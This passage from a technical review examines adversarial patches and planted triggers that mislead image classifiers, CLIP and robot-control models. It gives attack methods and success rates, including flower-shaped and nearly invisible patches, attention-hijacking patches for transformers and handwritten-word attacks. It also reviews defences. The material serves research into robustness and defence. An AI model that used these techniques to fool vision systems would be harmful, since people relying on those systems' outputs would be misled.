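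Entrants also had to name four secret triggers, all natural objects. Yun's team found all four: a spoon for "lawn mower", a carrot for "drum", a chair for "coho salmon" and a potted plant for "punching bag". Nicolson, whose method tests the network's sensitivity to words and makes no images, also found all four. An entry that used SNAFUE found only the spoon. It guessed boxing gloves for "punching bag". That was not the secret trigger, but it may well be a real shortcut, since gloves and punching bags are found in the same gyms.

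No method has reliably revealed the style triggers. People did worse than chance at identifying them even when shown all nine sets of images, although an elephant skin texture made the network classify images as "ice cream" every time. Evidently, a network's output can be controlled by a texture that people can't find in optimized images. The benchmark may also overstate how well these methods work, because planted triggers tend to create strong associations and natural shortcuts may be harder to find.

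### Flowers that register as pineapples

Doan, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, restricted the search to flowers. They used 945 pictures of flowers from Google Images to train a generator that turns a list of 128 numbers into a flower. The software adjusts the list until the flower makes the network classify enough photographs as the target class. If that fails, the software starts again with another flower.

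These patches are universal. Doan and colleagues found each one using 100 photographs and tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. Patches for "custard apple", "artichoke", "pineapple" and "conch" succeeded on 94% to 95% of the pictures. The "conch" flower also worked in nine positions, with success rates of 91.8% to 96.5%.

Ordinary flowers don't have this effect. On 1,000 photographs, the network's error rate was 21.1% without a patch, 24.9% with patches of random colour and 30.5% with random flowers, counting any wrong answer as an error. Yet in one survey of 250 people, 90% said the adversarial flowers looked natural, compared with 12% for patches made by Brown and colleagues' method. In another survey, 97.2% said real flowers looked natural and 89.6% said the adversarial ones did.

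A natural-looking flower can still contain class imagery. An artichoke is a flower bud, and pineapples and custard apples are covered in overlapping or knobbly segments that petals could resemble. Doan and colleagues asked people whether the patches looked natural, which doesn't show whether anyone could see a pineapple in them.

Their face recognition experiment gives stronger evidence. An adversarial flower patch in the corner of the picture, covering about 20% of it, made a network identify up to 97.28% of photographs as Barack Obama. Random flowers only raised the network's error rate from 5.26% to 6.02%. A flower has no obvious resemblance to Obama's face, so the patch probably works without class imagery, though a network trained only on faces may treat flowers differently from an ImageNet classifier.

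Patches disguised as flowers need more space than undisguised ones, and must cover more than 10% of the picture to work well. At that size, they do about as well on VGG16 as an undisguised toaster patch and much better than the disguised toaster patch. When Doan and colleagues removed the requirement that patches look like flowers, patches covering 2% of the picture made the target class the top prediction 98.1% of the time, averaged over Karmon and colleagues' 14 targets.

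### Toaster patches that people can't see

Dutta and Zhang's faint patches, which people rarely noticed, also target "toaster". The patches, generated with their IAP method, cover 14% of the picture and caused four networks to classify 99.1% to 99.6% of ImageNet photographs as "toaster".

IAP patches aren't universal. The software chooses a position for each photograph, looking for a region that matters to the network and has enough texture to hide changes. It starts from the pixels already there and repeatedly applies

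δ ← δ − η × ḡ × δ / S

where δ is the colour value of a pixel, η is the step size, ḡ is the gradient averaged over red, green and blue, and S is high where people would easily notice a change. Because ḡ is the same for all three colours, each step multiplies them by nearly the same factor. A brown pixel gets lighter or darker but stays brown. A separate penalty discourages visible changes, and the search stops once "toaster" reaches 90%.

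The finished patch therefore looks like the piece of the photograph it replaced. It shows that a network can output "toaster" when people see no toaster, but it is weak evidence about universal patches because it only had to work in that photograph. The flowers are better evidence that a universal patch doesn't need an obvious picture of its target, since they had to work on every photograph.

Changes in brightness could still form a very faint toaster. A simple check would be to magnify the difference between the patch and the original pixels. However, the perturbations that Park and colleagues fitted to single photographs looked like noise even when magnified.

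## How the imagery depends on the model attacked

An attacker can make a patch look like a flower by restricting the search. The patch's appearance also depends on the network attacked, because networks that have learned different cues for a class should respond to different patches. Most of the patches described so far target convolutional networks with ordinary training. Changing the training or the design changes how well patches work, and in one family of models a handwritten word can have the same effect as a patch.

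### Ten patches on 127 networks

Pintor and colleagues optimized their ten patches against AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet together, then tested them on 127 networks. The targets are a banana and nine manufactured objects: soap dispenser, cornet, plate, cup, typewriter keyboard, electric guitar, hair spray, sock and cellular phone. The paper prints each patch next to its label but doesn't describe the imagery or test whether people recognize it. The success rates combine all ten patches, so it's unclear from them whether the keyboard, with its repeated keys, did better than the phone, as Karmon and colleagues' results would suggest.

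Detailed figures cover 15 of the networks, in groups of three:

| Networks | Accuracy without a patch | Accuracy with a patch | Target ranked first | Target in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to make the patches | 56.2–69.7% | 9.4–28.9% | 25.6–61.0% | 61.3–92.6% |
| Other standard networks | 69.6–73.7% | 41.2–54.1% | 1.7–10.6% | 14.1–48.2% |
| Trained to withstand blur, noise and similar changes | 56.6–76.9% | 19.1–63.2% | 2.0–9.3% | 18.1–33.0% |
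| Trained on much more data | 73.5–83.8% | 50.7–77.4% | 0.8–10.4% | 12.5–49.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 53.5–64.1% | 38.5–49.5% | 0.3–0.5% | 3.4–5.1% |

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a robust network. At each step, the software alters the training pictures in the most harmful way it can find within a set limit, and then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered pictures correctly. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that minimize

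E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where L is the loss, y is the correct label and Δ is the set of allowed changes, which are usually too faint for people to notice.

The patches almost never made the adversarially trained networks predict the target class, but they lowered those networks' accuracy by 13 to 15.5 percentage points, compared with 20 to 28 points for the other standard networks. Some of the loss must come from covering 5% of the picture. When Pintor and colleagues used random patches instead, they could predict each network's accuracy well from its accuracy on clean pictures. With the optimized patches, the adversarially trained networks did better than the overall trend predicted, so their training gives some protection against an attack it wasn't designed for.

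The patches may fail on the robust networks because they transfer poorly, so the failure doesn't show that these networks are unaffected by the imagery. The patches also failed on MobileNet, a standard network that predicted the target only 1.7% of the time, and on one of the networks trained on more data, which predicted it 0.8% of the time. The three adversarially trained networks are all ResNet-50s, and the 15 networks don't include a ResNet-50 with ordinary training for comparison.

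The top-ten figures are slightly better evidence of a real difference, since even MobileNet ranked the target in its top ten almost three times as often as any of the robust networks did. A class picked at random would be in the top ten 1% of the time, so the patches may have raised the target's score a little even in the robust networks. But cups and plates appear in many photographs, and the paper doesn't report how often the targets reached the top ten without patches.

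*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) describes a method that combines crops from six photographs, none of which a network assigns to the target class, and checks whether the network assigns the combined picture to that class. It worked for 71.0% of classes on an ordinary ResNet-50, with an average target probability of 0.619, and for 42.9% on a robust ResNet-50, with an average of 0.190. The crops contain no patterns tuned to another network's weights, so poor transfer of such patterns can't explain the gap. Perhaps the robust network needs more than a collection of suitable parts. It may also assign lower probabilities to pictures in general, which would reduce the average even if it used the same cues.

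### Optimizing images against a robust network

Optimizing images directly against a robust network is a better way to learn what it responds to. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, an attacker could reverse the link between total brightness and the label with a faint change to the image. Adversarial training would therefore make brightness a poor cue, so the network would rely on the large, dark stripe. An image optimized to raise that network's "cat" score would need a stripe that people could see.

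Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, changed whole images step by step to raise an adversarially trained ResNet-50's score for a class. The resulting images looked like objects of that class, even without the extra constraints that feature visualization usually needs. The paper shows randomly selected examples rather than the best ones.

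Some of the likeness came from the starting point. The researchers began each image with a random blur whose colours and layout matched the statistics of photographs of the target class, which made the search easier than starting a patch from random pixels. The starting point can't explain all of the likeness, because they also turned photographs of other classes and hand-drawn sketches into images resembling the target.

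Santurkar and colleagues' images are less realistic than their high Inception Score implies. This score is high when another network classifies the images confidently and they cover many classes. Their images scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN and 331.9 for real photographs. On a second measure, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, they scored 36.0 and BigGAN scored 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, including the one used to compute the Inception Score.

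In their closest experiment to a patch, they filled in a missing part of a photograph. The software raised the score of the photograph's own class while penalizing changes outside the gap, and the filled-in regions looked much like the originals. This is easier than making a universal patch, because when most of a dog is already in the picture, the search only has to continue it. A universal "dog" patch has to work even on a picture of a teapot.

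A robust network can also rely on shortcuts. When Santurkar and colleagues trained one kind of robust classifier only to tell horses from zebras, they couldn't use it to convincingly turn one animal into the other in images, apparently because the classifier relied on the background. A patch made against such a network might show realistic background, such as grass.

### Patches against networks trained to resist them

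Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, did look at universal patches made against specially trained networks. Their networks had learned to resist patches, however, and not the faint changes used by Santurkar and colleagues. The pictures came from Tiny ImageNet and were only 64 pixels wide, with patches covering 14% of the area. The table gives each network's accuracy against the strongest attack they found:

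| Training | Clean pictures | Strongest patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 2% |
| Against patches fitted to each picture | 57% | 6% |
| Against patches shared within a batch of pictures | 58% | 6% |
| Against one universal patch, updated throughout | 49% | 9% |
| Against 1,000 universal patches, updated throughout | 59% | 53% |

The researchers thought that many of the successful patches resembled their targets. They saw a police van in a patch against the ordinary network, a ladybug and an orange in patches against the third network in the table, and the markings of a fire salamander in a patch against the fourth. The ladybug is the best evidence of class imagery because that search started from random pixels, whereas the search that found the orange started from a crop of a photograph. For the van and the salamander, the software filtered out fine detail, which may have made the patches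 easier to recognize.

The searches against the last network produced nothing that the researchers could interpret. Those patches barely worked, and there is no particular reason to expect a failed search to produce a recognizable image. The result is therefore weak evidence against the idea that robust networks lead to more realistic images.

The same paper reports a different outcome for a traffic-light detector. A patch optimized against the defended detector looked somewhat like traffic lights. Patches lowered the defended detector's average precision from 0.41 to 0.35, and the ordinary detector's from 0.41 to 0.09. The training may have removed the easier ways of fooling the detector, so that optimization had to produce something close to the real object, which would make a false detection on the patch a fairly understandable mistake.

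Casper and colleagues also report that adversarial training helps against their feature-level patches, but a lower success rate doesn't show that the remaining successful patches look more like their targets. The claim about robust networks is therefore well supported for whole pictures but largely untested for universal patches. To test it directly, researchers could use one method to make patches for the same targets against an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50, then ask people who don't know the targets to name what they see.

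### Transformers and attention

Vision transformers combine information from different parts of a picture in another way. They cut the picture into square tiles, usually 16 pixels wide, and turn each tile into a list of numbers called a token. An extra token, the class token, collects evidence from the others and determines the answer. In each layer, leaving out some details, token i becomes a weighted mixture of all the tokens:

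x_i(new) = Σ_j α_ij x_j, with α_ij = e^(Z_ij) / Σ_k e^(Z_ik)

Here Z_ij measures how well token j's key matches token i's query, and α_ij is the attention weight from token i to token j.

A picture 224 pixels wide has 196 tiles, which makes 197 tokens with the class token. If they all match equally well, each gets about 0.5% of the attention. If one tile's Z is 8 higher than the rest, that tile gets about 94%. In the ResNet-50 arithmetic earlier, every region had a fixed 1/49 share of the average, so a small patch could succeed only by providing very strong evidence, whereas in a transformer it can also increase its share.

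This is a reason to expect less class imagery in transformer patches. An untargeted patch could succeed just by drawing attention away from the rest of the image, but a targeted patch still needs content that favours its target, because attention determines only how much that content counts.

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, trained transformers and ResNets of similar size with identical settings and fitted each patch to a single photograph. An untargeted patch covering one tile fooled the transformer DeiT-small 61.5% of the time and ResNet-50 30.6% of the time. When the patch had to produce a randomly chosen class, the rates were 24.9% and 7.4%.

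They also repeated the gradient test of Karmon and colleagues. The largest gradient towards the wrong class was inside the patch for 9.63% of patches on DeiT-small but only 0.25% on ResNet-50, and attention maps showed the transformer attending to the patch. A network that uses the same tiles but has no attention was about as hard to fool as a ResNet, which suggests that attention is the weak point. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) calls the effect "attention hijack".

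An ordinary patch search doesn't fully exploit this weakness. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) calculated that the gradient through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the tokens' content, so the search mostly changes content. They added a term that rewards the patch for attracting attention from the class token. With a one-tile patch in the corner, the ordinary search reduced the accuracy of the transformer ViT-B from 85.0% to 13.5%, and the search with the added term reduced it to 2.6%. The attention that Gu and colleagues observed could still be a side effect of ordinary patches, since very unusual content may attract attention even when the search barely optimizes for it.

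Lovisotto and colleagues then removed the classes from the objective altogether. For DETR, an object detector that uses attention, they optimized a patch only to attract attention to its own location. This objective included no object or label, so nothing in it pushed the patch towards class imagery. The standard detection score fell from 54.41 to 2.05 on one version of DETR, but only from 53.00 to 29.52 on another. This is a very clear example of a patch that works without depicting anything, though it hides objects rather than making a classifier report a chosen class.

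Gu and colleagues give the best evidence about targeted patches in an appendix. They couldn't recognize the target in patches fitted to one photograph and one position, whether the network was a ResNet or a transformer. When they changed the photograph and position at every step, as Karmon and colleagues had done, they could recognize objects or parts of objects from the target class with both architectures. They concluded that recognizability depends more on the attack method than on the architecture. They already knew the target classes when they judged the patches, and they show only a few examples, but the result fits the earlier explanation that averaging brings out class imagery.

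Tiles limit how a transformer patch can move. Patches fitted to one photograph on the small transformer DeiT-tiny still worked 29.15% of the time after a shift of a whole tile, but only 2.54% of the time after a shift of one pixel, which splits the pattern differently between tiles. Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, avoided this limit by training a generator to produce universal, targeted patches that work in any position. These patches also withstand random noise and colour transfer, so they probably don't depend on exact shades, but this doesn't show whether they contain recognizable shapes.

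### Words as patches

CLIP, a network trained on pictures paired with captions, classifies a picture by choosing the written label that matches it most closely. In 2021, Goh and colleagues showed that an attacker can mislead CLIP with a handwritten word, without access to the network's weights. If a note with "iPod" written on it is attached to some other object, CLIP may answer "iPod". *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) illustrates the same attack with "tiger" written on a photograph.

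Anyone who can read would know the target of a patch showing the word "tiger", but the patch contains no class imagery, because the word isn't part of a tiger's appearance. The word is a shortcut, presumably because captions often repeat words that are visible in the picture. Imagery in optimized patches may also be harder to identify for this reason, since a patch made against CLIP could contain fragments of letters that people looking for stripes would overlook.

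Researchers have since worked out much of how a written word affects CLIP's answer. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote wrong labels on photographs and trained simple classifiers to identify either the object or the word from CLIP's class token after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. At the last layer, the classifiers identified the word more than 99% of the time in every model tested.

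Each layer of a transformer contains several attention mechanisms, called heads, that work in parallel. Hufe and colleagues put text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went to that area. A few heads in the later layers gave it an unusually large share. Reducing these heads' attention to the picture weakened the written word's effect on the model's answer, and increasing their attention strengthened it.

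They then switched off the heads that mattered most, at most 10.1% of the total. This raised accuracy on photographs with misleading words by up to 22.06 percentage points and lowered it by less than one point on ordinary photographs from the same 100 ImageNet classes. The word therefore acts through parts of the network that CLIP hardly uses to recognize those objects. Nobody seems to have traced the toaster patch through a classifier in similar detail.

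### What a patch activates inside a network

Some of the activity that a patch causes has nothing to do with its target. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) compared the first layer of a ResNet-50 on 3,334 ImageNet photographs with and without patches. The patches produced dense clusters of strong activity. A small detector trained on how these clusters change with the threshold for "strong" was at least 96.64% accurate in image classification tests. The first layer of such a network responds to simple features such as edges and areas of colour, so this activity can't represent a toaster or a ladybug. It probably reflects how much contrast the search puts into a small area.

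Researchers can examine later layers with sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into separate features. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* describes suppressing selected features as a defence against misleading words.

Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, applied the method to models that control a robot using camera images and written instructions. They switched a universal patch on and off while the robot worked and found features whose activity rose and fell with it. They then suppressed one of these features whenever a separate detector detected the patch. With the patch appearing ten times per attempt, one model's success rate rose from 26.0% to 32.4%, still far below its 54.4% without an attack. A second model's success rate rose only from 6.2% to 7.6%.

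This is a small gain, and the study has limited bearing on class imagery because the patch was untargeted and the model outputs movements instead of classes. The researchers chose the feature because it tracked the patch, which doesn't establish what the feature represents. But the patch seems to activate something the robot also uses in its normal work, since the first model's success rate fell from 54.4% to 35.2% when they suppressed the feature all the time, with no patch in view.
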